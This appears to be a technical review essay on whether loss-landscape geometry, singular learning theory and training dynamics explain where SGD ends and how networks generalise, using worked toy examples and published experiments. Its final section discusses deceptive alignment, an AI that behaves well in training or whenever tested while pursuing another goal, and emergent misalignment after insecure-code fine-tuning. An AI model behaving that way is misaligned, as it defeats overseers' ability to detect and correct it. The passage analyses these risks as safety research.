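Suppose region A has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, while region B has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, the free energy is about 179 for A and 445 for B, so the posterior strongly favours A, which fits slightly worse but is simpler. With 100,000 examples, the free energy is about 11,115 for A and 10,576 for B. The preference switches at about 43,000 examples, an abrupt change called a phase transition.

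Adding one more example raises the free energy by about L + λ/n, which is the model's expected loss on that example before learning from it. A low λ therefore means that having to learn the weights from data adds little to the expected loss. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) estimated λ at about 39 for a language model with 33 million parameters, whereas d/2 would be 16.5 million. They sampled weights near the trained ones and measured how much the loss rose on average.

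In the theory, L is the expected loss over the data distribution, not the training loss. A network that has memorised its training examples can have a very degenerate training loss, but its expected loss is high. So a small λ computed from the training loss alone does not guarantee good predictions.

### What a low learning coefficient explains

Defenders of singular learning theory think degeneracy is central to understanding deep learning. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) argues that degenerate points make the Laplace approximation fail and give rise to the puzzle of generalisation. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with a leading proponent, presents the theory as an account of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep networks.

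In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) disagrees that the theory explains generalisation. He argues that networks must favour simple functions, and that the important question is where this preference comes from. Preferring low λ means preferring some functions over others, but not necessarily the right ones.

Skalse gives an example with polynomials, and a smaller one makes the same point. Let the only data point be x = 1, y = 1, and let the model have one weight:

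f(x) = (1 − w)·x + w·x⁴ + w·(w − 1)²

The model fits exactly at w = 0, where f(x) = x, and at w = 1, where f(x) = x⁴. With half the squared error as the loss, the learning coefficient λ is ½ at w = 0 and ¼ at w = 1. If we start with a uniform prior and observe the point 10,000 times, the posterior gives x⁴ about nine times the probability of x. Changing the last term to w²·(w − 1) reverses this preference. The learning coefficient correctly predicts which function the posterior favours, but the preference depends on how we write the model.

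In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender of the theory thinks it comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. The defender agrees that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks generalise on real data, though it does reduce that question to why networks trained on natural data have low λ and low loss. Skalse accepts that this reduction is useful, and both expect low λ to go with simplicity in real networks.

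The disagreement was therefore partly about presentation. Jesse Hoogland had titled his introduction to the theory "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick". The defender calls the title "clickbaity" but considers the article more careful, and accepts that some readers came away believing the theory explained more than it does.

It is also unclear whether the formula applies to real networks, even under Bayesian learning, because it describes what happens when n grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory) points out that the number of examples needed could in the worst case be exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

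Exact degeneracy is also fragile. If the loss is w⁴ + 0.001·w², λ is strictly ½, because w² dominates close enough to zero. But the w⁴ term dominates wherever the loss is above about 0.000002, so with fewer than about 500,000 examples the posterior behaves more as if λ were ¼. In one of the post's examples, a matrix's singular values shrink gradually, with no clear gap between large and negligible ones, and treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. According to the post, the measurements are still useful even where the theory of degenerate points does not explain them.

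The weights that compute one function also need not lie in one small region. In the two-weight model they form an infinite curve. In a network with a hidden layer of 100 distinct units, reordering the units gives about 10^158 copies of the same solution. A function's total probability is the sum over all these regions, and when there are many parameters and few examples, λ at one point may give little information about the total.

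### How far SGD resembles a Bayesian posterior

Most of the theory's results concern Bayesian inference. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which is favourable to the theory, acknowledges that SGD need not find the parameters most probable under the posterior. In the two-weight model with label 0, for example, the posterior slowly gathers around the origin as n grows, because the two lines of minima cross there. Gradient descent with small steps from (2, 0.5) instead stops at about (1.94, 0), because the gradient is zero everywhere on the axis.

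Noise can change this. Label noise would push the weights along the axis towards the origin, where the trace is lowest. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) mentions proofs that SGD converges to degenerate solutions in quadratic models of this kind, but leaves open how far the geometry of the training loss explains how SGD moves more generally.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker propose a more general connection. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the low-loss regions are the pores. Their argument has three steps.

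1. In a region where λ is roughly constant, they approximate the gradient noise by a single diffusion coefficient D, which depends on λ and on how quickly SGD spreads through the region.
2. If SGD reaches a steady state there, the probability of finding it at weights w is proportional to e^(−L(w)/D), with the step-size factor set to 1.
3. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to e^(−nL(w)). SGD therefore behaves like a posterior based on 1/D examples instead of n. Statisticians call this a tempered posterior.

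To test this, they trained many identical networks on a small artificial dataset with two classes arranged in crescents. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share with its probability under an approximate Bayesian posterior. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD solutions than the posterior assigned to it. After they corrected for D, the two distributions almost matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

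The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because D depends on a length scale chosen by checking how well the theory fitted the SGD results. The same study also measured how far the weights move in larger networks. In three small language models, the distance grew as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.32 and 0.49, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary random walk. This supports slow diffusion, but it does not test whether SGD visits solutions in Bayesian proportions.

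The derivation assumes large batches, small steps and a steady state, which may not exist. It also describes the distribution within a region. Two regions with different λ can have different values of D. Even if SGD samples each region as the theory predicts, the share of runs that enter each region can depend on where training starts.

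## Why the end point depends on the whole course of training

A stability analysis shows which minima an optimiser could stay at, but when there are several, it does not show which one a run will reach.

### Two identical minima

Consider a single weight w with the loss

L(w) = ¼(w² − 1)²

The loss is zero at w = −1 and w = 1, with a hump of height ¼ between them. The curvature is 3w² − 1, which equals 2 at both minima, so gradient descent can stay at either with any step size below 1. The loss around one minimum is a mirror image of the loss around the other, so any measure of flatness has the same value at both.

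Each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 + η(1 − w²). When the steps are small, this factor is positive, so w never changes sign. A run that starts at 0.01 therefore ends at 1, and one that starts at −0.01 ends at −1. If we draw the starting weight from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, about 69% of runs end at 1. We could not have calculated this figure by analysing only the two minima.

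The end point depends on the start in a more complicated way when the steps are larger. With η = 0.1, a run from 3.3 ends at 1, but a run from 3.4 jumps over the hump to −0.19 and ends at −1.

### Starting from a bad place

The starting point can also matter a great deal in real image classifiers, as Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a network to fit these copies. Starting from those weights, they trained the network on the original images with the correct labels. This second stage did not reward the network for any mistakes, unlike the poisoned training in the previous section.

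They tested four architectures on four datasets. Plain SGD usually fitted the correct labels perfectly from either random weights or the bad start, but the bad start lowered test accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
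| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

From the bad start, plain SGD moved the weights by only about 20% of their final length, compared with 95% from a random start. It seems to have stopped at the first perfect fit it reached. With all three additions, the weights moved by more than 12 times their final length, although weight decay inflates this figure by shrinking the final weights.

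Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps SGD find good solutions by changing the loss far from any minimum, as well as by favouring some perfect fits over others. That may be right for weight decay and augmentation, but momentum almost closed the gap by itself without changing the loss. At the momentum setting they used, steps in a consistent direction build up to about ten times their usual length, so momentum may have acted much like a larger step size. They acknowledge that unusually large steps might also get plain SGD away from a bad start.

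They did not measure curvature, so the bad solutions may have been sharper than the good ones. Even so, plain SGD settled at both kinds of solution with the same step sizes and batch size. Label noise can move a network away from such a bad solution, as in the experiment by Damian, Ma and Lee, who used this recipe to produce the worse of their two starting points.

### How early the outcome is settled

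Nobody trains a network on random labels first in ordinary practice, but small differences early in an ordinary run can also have lasting effects.

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the early phase of training determines how much curvature a run meets. In their model, the sharpness rises until SGD becomes unstable along the steepest direction, and then rises no further. They call this the break-even point. With a larger step size or a smaller batch, SGD reaches it sooner and at a lower sharpness. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the sharpness peaked at about 26 with a step size of 0.1 and about 211 with a step size of 0.01. These values are close to 2 divided by the step size, which gives 20 and 200. The peak came early, when training accuracy was around 60%.

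Even when the curvature peaks early, later training can still change it. The runs also differed in step size later in training, and cutting the step size at the edge of stability lets the sharpness rise again. Jastrzębski and colleagues leave the effect on generalisation to future work.

There is better evidence that early training determines the region where a run ends. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training each with a different random order of examples and different augmentation. They measured the error of networks along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its ends. If there is almost no barrier, the two networks are linearly connected. In the one-weight example,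 the line from −1 to 1 passes over the hump, so the loss has a barrier of ¼.

When the copies separated at the very start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one trained on MNIST. This barrier almost vanished if they separated after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or 1.5% for a VGG-16. On ImageNet, it took 20% of training for a ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. Copies that separated later might have stayed connected only because they had less time left to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also gave every copy of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full training run after they separated, which made no difference.

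In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with exactly the same batches and augmentation, and changed only the weights of one copy. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a large loss barrier between the copies by the end of training. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial increase in step size reduced the sensitivity but did not remove it. Pretrained networks were usually far less sensitive, although more pretraining sometimes made the language models BERT and OLMo more sensitive during fine-tuning.

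Two solutions that compute the same function can still have a barrier on the straight line between them. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and lie in the same curved valley, yet the loss rises to about 2.05 halfway along the line between them. In larger networks, reordering the hidden units can also create a barrier. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any such reordering, but this did not lower the barriers. They also found that the networks differed in their internal activations.

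Two networks may not be interchangeable even when no barrier separates them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the splitting experiment with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Copies that separated later could have low loss all along the line between them but higher curvature in the middle. Gradient noise tends to push SGD away from high curvature, so it may keep such copies apart even without a loss barrier.

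For ordinary image classifiers, the choice of region may matter little for accuracy. The ResNet-20s that Frankle and colleagues trained reached 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across random starts. The region mattered much more in fine-tuned language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT that had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the random weights of the output layer. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the copies formed two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between the groups.

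The two groups had learned different strategies. Networks in one group largely ignored word order, so they tended to label "the dog scared the cat" as implying "the cat scared the dog". Those in the other group used sentence structure. On sentences designed to expose the first strategy, a network's group predicted its accuracy far better than its sharpness did. In a similar experiment on recognising paraphrases, networks near the boundary between groups sometimes crossed it during training, while those near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it. Juneja and colleagues measured these barriers on held-out data, not training data, so the groups need not be separate basins of the training loss. But the result shows that chance events during fine-tuning can determine how a network generalises, at least to unusual sentences.

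### Joining local analyses into a path

The best defence of local analysis is that it can be applied at every step of training, not just at the final minimum. The gradient at the starting point gives the first step, the gradient at the next point gives the second, and so on to the end. In the one-weight example, this method correctly predicts that a run starting at 0.01 ends at 1. Although each step uses only local information, predicting the end point this way requires knowing the starting point and the loss along the whole path.

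Such a chain explains more than a simulation would if a simpler rule can replace the individual steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) give such a rule for full-batch gradient descent, including at the edge of stability, in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. Their central flow is a smooth path that approximates the average position of the oscillating weights. They derive it in four steps for the case where one eigenvalue has reached the limit.

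1. Write the weights as a smoothly moving average plus an oscillation x along the top eigenvector.
2. Average the gradient over the oscillation. The part proportional to x cancels, which leaves ∇L plus the push towards lower sharpness from self-stabilisation, now ½σ²·∇S, where σ² is the average of x².
3. Choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at 2/η. This gives σ² = 2α/β, with α and β as in self-stabilisation.
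4. Put this value back into the averaged gradient. The component of ∇L along ∇S cancels, and the weights follow what is left downhill.

The central flow follows the path of steepest descent until the sharpness reaches 2/η, then moves along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The step size η sets both the speed of the flow and the size of this region. The loss along the central flow never rises, even when the loss of the actual run spikes. The same approach works when several eigenvalues are at 2/η.

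Cohen and colleagues tested this on six small architectures, including a vision transformer and a recurrent network. The central flow generally stayed close to the weights of the actual run, while the path of steepest descent drifted away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss and the size of the oscillations. It was less accurate with large steps, with cross-entropy loss and in networks with ReLU units.

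They derived the central flow informally and supported it by experiment. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since identified a regime in which it is the formal limit of gradient descent. Another model, *Edge Flow* (2026), adds an equation for the size of the oscillation, and so reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η when it first reaches that value. The central flow and Edge Flow both matched gradient descent well in a convolutional network. *Rod Flow* (2026) follows the oscillations more closely in a two-variable example that begins beside a minimum too sharp for gradient descent. The central flow assumes a stable start, so it does not cover this case.

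Central flows do little to explain why a solution generalises. Cohen and colleagues chose not to focus on generalisation, and they note that their theory does not explain how limiting the sharpness affects what a network learns. In their experiments, the outputs of the network at the end of the central flow generally matched those of the network that gradient descent found. Testing the first network on new images could therefore predict how well the second will do, but it would not explain why.

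SGD may also not have a single average path that an equation could describe. Even if it does, the sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found would make that path hard to predict from the start, because a tiny early error could lead to a different basin.

### Bounds on everywhere training could go

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) study generalisation without following a particular training path. They fix a sequence of random batches and imagine runs that started a very long time ago from every point in a large region. The set of points that these runs approach is the attractor, and their theorem bounds the largest generalisation gap anywhere on it.

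The bound depends on what the paper calls the sharpness dimension. Each direction with curvature h contributes the logarithm of |1 − ηh|, which is positive if a step stretches small displacements along that direction and negative if it shrinks them. For SGD, the paper uses the batch Hessian and takes the worst case over the attractor. It adds the logarithms from the largest down until the next one would make the total negative. If the values are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, the first two add up to 0.1 and the third would take the total below zero, so the dimension is 2 + 0.1/0.3, or about 2.33.

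If the loss is between 0 and B and there are n training examples, the main term of the bound is

4B·√(D·log(1/δ)/n)

where D is the sharpness dimension and δ is a small distance in parameter space. Another term grows with how much the attractor depends on the training data. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the main term alone exceeds B, and the bound is therefore useless, unless D is below about 680.

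Tuci and colleagues stress that D is smaller than the number of parameters at the edge of stability, but it can still be huge. If η = 0.1 and one direction has curvature 22, its logarithm is 0.18. If a million other directions each have curvature 0.00001, their logarithms are about −0.000001, and it takes about 182,000 of them to cancel the first, so D is about 182,000. Nearly flat directions therefore increase this measure of complexity, although they count as a good sign in the argument from flat minima.

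The bound also cannot explain why one run does better than another on the same attractor. In the one-weight example, if we leave aside starts so distant that gradient descent diverges, the attractor is the whole interval from −1 to 1, so the bound has to cover both minima, although almost every run ends at just one of them. If plain SGD would stay indefinitely at the bad solutions that Liu and colleagues found, those solutions belong to the same attractor as the good ones. A valid bound on the gap in accuracy would then have to be at least 44 percentage points, the gap at the bad solutions, so it could not explain the gap of 15 points after a random start.

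In experiments, the sharpness dimension often tracked the generalisation gap better than the largest eigenvalue did. The experiments included a small MNIST network trained with 25 combinations of step size and batch size, and GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. When the researchers trained GPT-2 with AdamW, models that were sharper by the usual measure tended to have smaller gaps. But the researchers estimated the dimension from Hessians at a single setting of the weights near the end of training, not from the whole attractor. The experiments therefore support a local measure that uses all the eigenvalues, but they do not directly test the attractor theory.

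### What has to come from outside

Predicting where training will end requires knowing at least where it starts. Researchers choose how to draw the initial weights, and their usual methods work well with SGD. The experiments with bad starts show that SGD does not work well from every starting point, so good generalisation depends partly on the initialisation.

The architecture also matters, because it determines which function each setting of the weights computes. The central flow takes the loss as given, so it cannot explain why following it should lead to a good function in one architecture and a worse one in another. Wu and colleagues note in their tutorial that the bias of large steps depends on the architecture, the data, the loss function and other training settings. They fitted a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units to 30 noisy points and found that larger steps gave curves with fewer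 straight pieces. This preference comes from both the limit on sharpness and the way a ReLU network bends its output. The same limit could favour different functions in a different architecture.

The architecture and the data together determine which basins exist and how large they are. These facts do not determine how often training reaches each basin, because the starting points that lead to a basin can lie far outside its region of low loss. In the one-weight example, every positive start leads to 1 when the steps are small, so the chance of reaching 1 is the chance that the initial weight is positive. In a real network, the boundaries between the sets of starting points that lead to different basins are so intricate that changing one weight can be enough to cross them.

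## Why the loss near a solution does not fix its behaviour on new inputs

Even if we knew exactly which minimum a run would reach, and the training loss everywhere around it, we could not work out from this what the network does on inputs outside the training set.

### One landscape, two functions

Take half the squared error as the loss. Let r_i be the network's error on example i, and g_i the gradient of its output on that example. The first and second derivatives of the training loss are

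∇L = (1/n) · Σ r_i·g_i

H = (1/n) · Σ (g_i·g_iᵀ + r_i·F_i)

where F_i is the matrix of second derivatives of the output on example i. At an interpolating minimum every r_i is zero, which leaves H = (1/n)·Σ g_i·g_iᵀ. Both sums run over the training examples only, as do the sums for all higher derivatives. The network's output on any other input appears nowhere.

We can therefore change a model's behaviour on new inputs without changing its landscape. For example, we can replace the two-weight model f(x) = w2·w1·x with f(x) = w2·w1·x². The only training input is x = 1, where x and x² are equal, so the two models have the same training loss at every setting of the weights. Gradient descent from the same start takes both through the same weights to the same minimum, with the same sharpness. At x = 3, the original model outputs 3 and the new one outputs 9.

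The general argument has four premises.

1. The training loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs on the training inputs.
2. If two models give the same outputs on those inputs at every parameter setting near their solutions, their training losses have the same values and derivatives there.
3. A local analysis uses only this information, along with the step size, the batch size and the separate loss on each training example, which can also be the same for both models.
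4. Two such models can give different outputs on other inputs.

Local analysis alone therefore cannot determine what a network does on new inputs. Harwani's two networks had the same trace but different largest eigenvalues, so another measure of curvature could distinguish them. Here every derivative of the loss is the same, so no measure of flatness can distinguish the networks.

### What the architecture adds

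A defender of flat minima can reply that the example compares two architectures, whereas in practice researchers choose one and compare settings of its weights. The same weights produce the outputs on training inputs and on new ones, so the architecture links the two sets of outputs.

Even two networks with the same architecture can have the same training loss around their solutions and behave differently on new inputs. Suppose all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a ReLU network has a hidden unit that computes max(0, x − 2). The unit outputs zero on every training input, even if its incoming weight and bias move by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.7. Changing its outgoing weight from 0 to 100 leaves the training loss the same throughout that neighbourhood but changes the network's output at x = 3 by 100. The unit's gradient is zero, so training on this loss leaves the outgoing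 weight at its initial value, and the initialisation determines the network's behaviour at x = 3.

For new inputs close to a training input, the tie is stronger. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Adding a small change δ to the input has the same effect as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weights, because

W(x + δ) = (W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²)·x

If small changes in the weights barely change the loss on an example, small changes in the input barely change it either. The theorems about flat solutions and smooth functions rely on this kind of connection.

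The argument from this equation has two limits. First, flatness describes the average loss over n examples, while the equation concerns only one of them. At an interpolating minimum, a weight change that raises the training loss by 0.0001 could raise the loss on one of 50,000 examples by as much as 5. Second, large changes in the input correspond to large changes in the weights. In the two-weight model, moving from x = 1 to x = 3 is equivalent to tripling w1, which is well outside the small neighbourhood that flatness describes.

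How much a small change in the input raises the loss depends on the architecture. If we move the input from 1 to 1.1 but keep the label at 1, the loss rises to 0.005 in the model with x and to about 0.022 in the model with x². The second loss is about four times the first, even though both models have the same loss landscape over the weights at the original input.

The architecture must also suit the data. If the true relationship is y = x, the first model predicts every new point correctly and the second does not. If it is y = x², the reverse is true. The single training point fits both relationships, and the landscape is the same in all four combinations. So flatness can help predict behaviour on new inputs once we know how the architecture treats them, but much of the explanation then comes from the architecture and how well it matches the data.

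In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues that the map from parameters to functions largely determines how a network generalises. He notes that replacing a fully connected network with a convolutional one often changes generalisation a great deal, while changing the optimiser usually has a much smaller effect.

### Data from the same source and data of another kind

Random sampling also connects the training data to new data from the same source. Suppose a hidden unit, fixed before the training data are drawn, is active on 1% of inputs from that source. The chance that it is inactive on all of 1,000 independent training examples is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Behaviour that affects many new inputs will therefore usually affect some training inputs too. Because the units in a trained network depend on the training data, a proof has to cover many possible units at once, which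 is why generalisation bounds include a penalty for capacity or for distance from a prior.

These bounds do not carry over to shifted data, which come from a different distribution. If the right answers stay the same and no input is more than five times as common in the new data as in the old, the error can be at most five times as large. But if the new data include inputs that the old source never produces, no such limit exists. For example, the unit that computes max(0, x − 2) outputs zero for every x between −1 and 1, so it doesn't affect predictions in that range however much data there is, but it can make every prediction above 2 badly wrong.

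### Classifiers that learned different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but from 0% to 66.2% on sentences that swapped subject and object.

Juneja and colleagues divided these networks into two groups by the loss barriers between them. They did the same for networks that recognise paraphrases and for networks that judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The table gives each group's average score, where 1 is perfect. The measures differ between tasks, so only scores within a row are comparable.

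| Task and data | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, ordinary | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| Inference, shifted | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Paraphrase, ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Paraphrase, shifted | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar, ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Grammar, shifted | 0.537 | 0.576 |

In the inference task, the 12 networks in the smaller group did much worse on shifted sentences. In the grammar task, the smaller group was a single network out of 48, and it did better than all the others. The barriers showed which networks belonged together, but Juneja and colleagues had to test them on specially written sentences to find out which rule each group had learned.

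*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) says that grouping the inference networks by barriers is essentially equivalent to grouping them by accuracy on the shifted sentences. This is somewhat too strong, since accuracy within the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The groups also differed slightly on ordinary data, so they differed in more than the rule they learned.

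Juneja and colleagues measured barriers on held-out data in their main experiments, but they also found a strong relation between barriers in the training loss and accuracy on shifted sentences. The training loss can therefore help to predict behaviour on shifted data, at least among networks with the same architecture and pretraining. However, these barriers depend on the loss between distant solutions, so they are not local information.

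In another test, they connected networks from the two groups by curved paths along which the loss on ordinary data stayed almost constant, but the loss on shifted sentences rose to a peak between the endpoints. Many networks therefore do worse on shifted sentences than the ones fine-tuning produced, even though their loss on ordinary data is nearly the same.

Pretraining also affects behaviour on new inputs. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective. Its fine-tuned copies did much better than BERT's on the shifted sentences and did not form clear groups.

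### Flat and confidently wrong

Walter and colleagues study a different kind of new input, adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They conclude that flatness protects a network against small changes to its input but not against larger ones.

As above, their proof turns input changes into weight changes, but it does so at the last layer. If the last layer multiplies features h by a matrix W, an input change that moves the features by d has the same effect as adding Wdhᵀ/‖h‖² to W. Low relative sharpness then limits the rise in loss. The proof also needs a limit on how far the features can move when the input changes. That limit depends on the earlier layers and does not follow from the curvature at the last layer.

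Opazo found that this proof omits a first-order term. At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes for the individual examples average to zero, but each may still be steep. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best prediction is a probability of 2/3 for label 1. Changing x to 0.99 lowers this probability slightly, so the loss on an example with label 1 rises by about 0.0023. The published bound allows a rise of only 0.000011.

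The slope term that Walter and colleagues left out matters in trained networks too. When Opazo moved the features in five CIFAR-10 classifiers by 0.1% of their length in the steepest direction, the slope term was typically about 11 times as large as their proxy-based curvature term. A flat network is therefore robust to small feature changes on an example only if the slope there is also small. Opazo's corrected bound replaces the curvature at the example with the largest curvature the last layer could have for any features, so low curvature at the example no longer improves the guarantee.

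Walter and colleagues ran experiments that do not depend on the faulty proof. They altered images step by step to increase the loss of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Relative sharpness rose at first and peaked where the network switched to a wrong answer. It then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in that answer, while the loss stayed high.

With cross-entropy loss, the curvature (Hessian) of the loss on one example with respect to the last layer's weights depends on the features and the predicted probabilities, but not on the label. Suppose a network with two classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. The loss is about 0.01 if the picture shows a cat and about 4.6 if it shows a dog. The curvature is the same in both cases, about 1/25 of what it would be for the same features if both probabilities were 0.5. Low curvature on an example can therefore indicate that the network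 is confident, whether or not its prediction is correct.

Walter and colleagues also multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the networks flatter, and the loss stayed nearly constant for longer as the researchers altered an image, before rising suddenly. But if the layer has no bias terms, this scaling doesn't change the network's predicted classes, so the flatter network is wrong on exactly the same altered images as the original.

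These experiments measure the loss on individual images, not the average training loss. They do not show that flat minima cause adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues found that networks that withstand adversarial examples can also have flat minima.

### When flatness helps on shifted data

Seeking flatness can still help, even though most of the correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured on shifted data were negative. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. After ordinary fine-tuning, a robot trained to pick up the cream cheese in a certain scene may still do so when asked for the butter.

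With the same training data, SAM improved success on new pairings of scenes and instructions by 60.2%, 55.9% and 217% on three sets of simulated tasks. It also worked better than other common ways of limiting changes during fine-tuning.

Zhang and Bisk assume that the pretrained model can already tell the instructions apart and that the required movements are within its range. On this account, flatness helps fine-tuning preserve an ability learned from earlier data. This would also fit the earlier CLIP results, where flatter solutions had moved further from the pretrained weights. Whether a flat solution does well on shifted data may depend on what pretraining taught the network and how much of that survives fine-tuning.

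### Predicting which goals training will produce

Some AI safety researchers have used arguments about basins or simplicity to predict what goals a trained system will have. *You Are What You Eat* compares a simple solution with an unintended goal in a broad basin to a more complex solution with the intended goal in a narrow one. The free energy from singular learning theory, nL + λ·log n, can favour the unintended goal even when the intended one fits the data better, provided the number of examples, n, is small enough. If both solutions fit equally well, more data only strengthens the preference for the simpler one.

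The paper presents this as a possibility and states two of the assumptions behind it. The preference belongs to a Bayesian posterior, so SGD has to follow that posterior as if the number of examples grew during training. The unintended goal also has to have the lower learning coefficient. As the polynomial example showed, the coefficient can depend on how we write the model, so we need to check this assumption for each architecture.

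In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) discusses systems that behave well in training only because this serves some other long-term goal. Such a system would behave almost exactly like an aligned one in training, so Hubinger looks at the biases of the training process to judge which is more likely. In one of his arguments, both systems need a model of the world and a way of planning, which would be about equally complex in each. The aligned system also needs exactly the right goal, whereas almost any long-term goal would do for the deceptive one, so a bias towards simplicity would favour the deceptive system.

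Robert Kirk objects in the comments that a deceptive system also has to represent the training objective in order to act on it. An aligned system could use the same representation as its goal, so the two systems' goals might be about equally simple. Kirk also doubts that training could easily turn a short-term goal into a long-term one.

To support a prediction, arguments of this kind would need evidence that training favours the kind of simplicity they describe. A goal with a short description need not correspond to a broad basin or a low learning coefficient. They would also need evidence of how often training reaches each solution from the usual starting points, and of what the networks in each basin do outside the training data. For BERT, finding out what the networks do required a set of sentences that exposed a known shortcut. Such tests could miss a system that behaves well whenever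 someone tests it, and *You Are What You Eat* argues for studying the internal structure of networks partly because testing alone is insufficient.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* examines language models that behave badly in many unrelated areas after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. It reports tests of 29 step-size schedules on one model and one dataset. No model in these tests had a similar or lower training loss and also behaved better elsewhere. In this setting, changing the schedule was not enough for a model to learn the narrow task without the broader bad behaviour.
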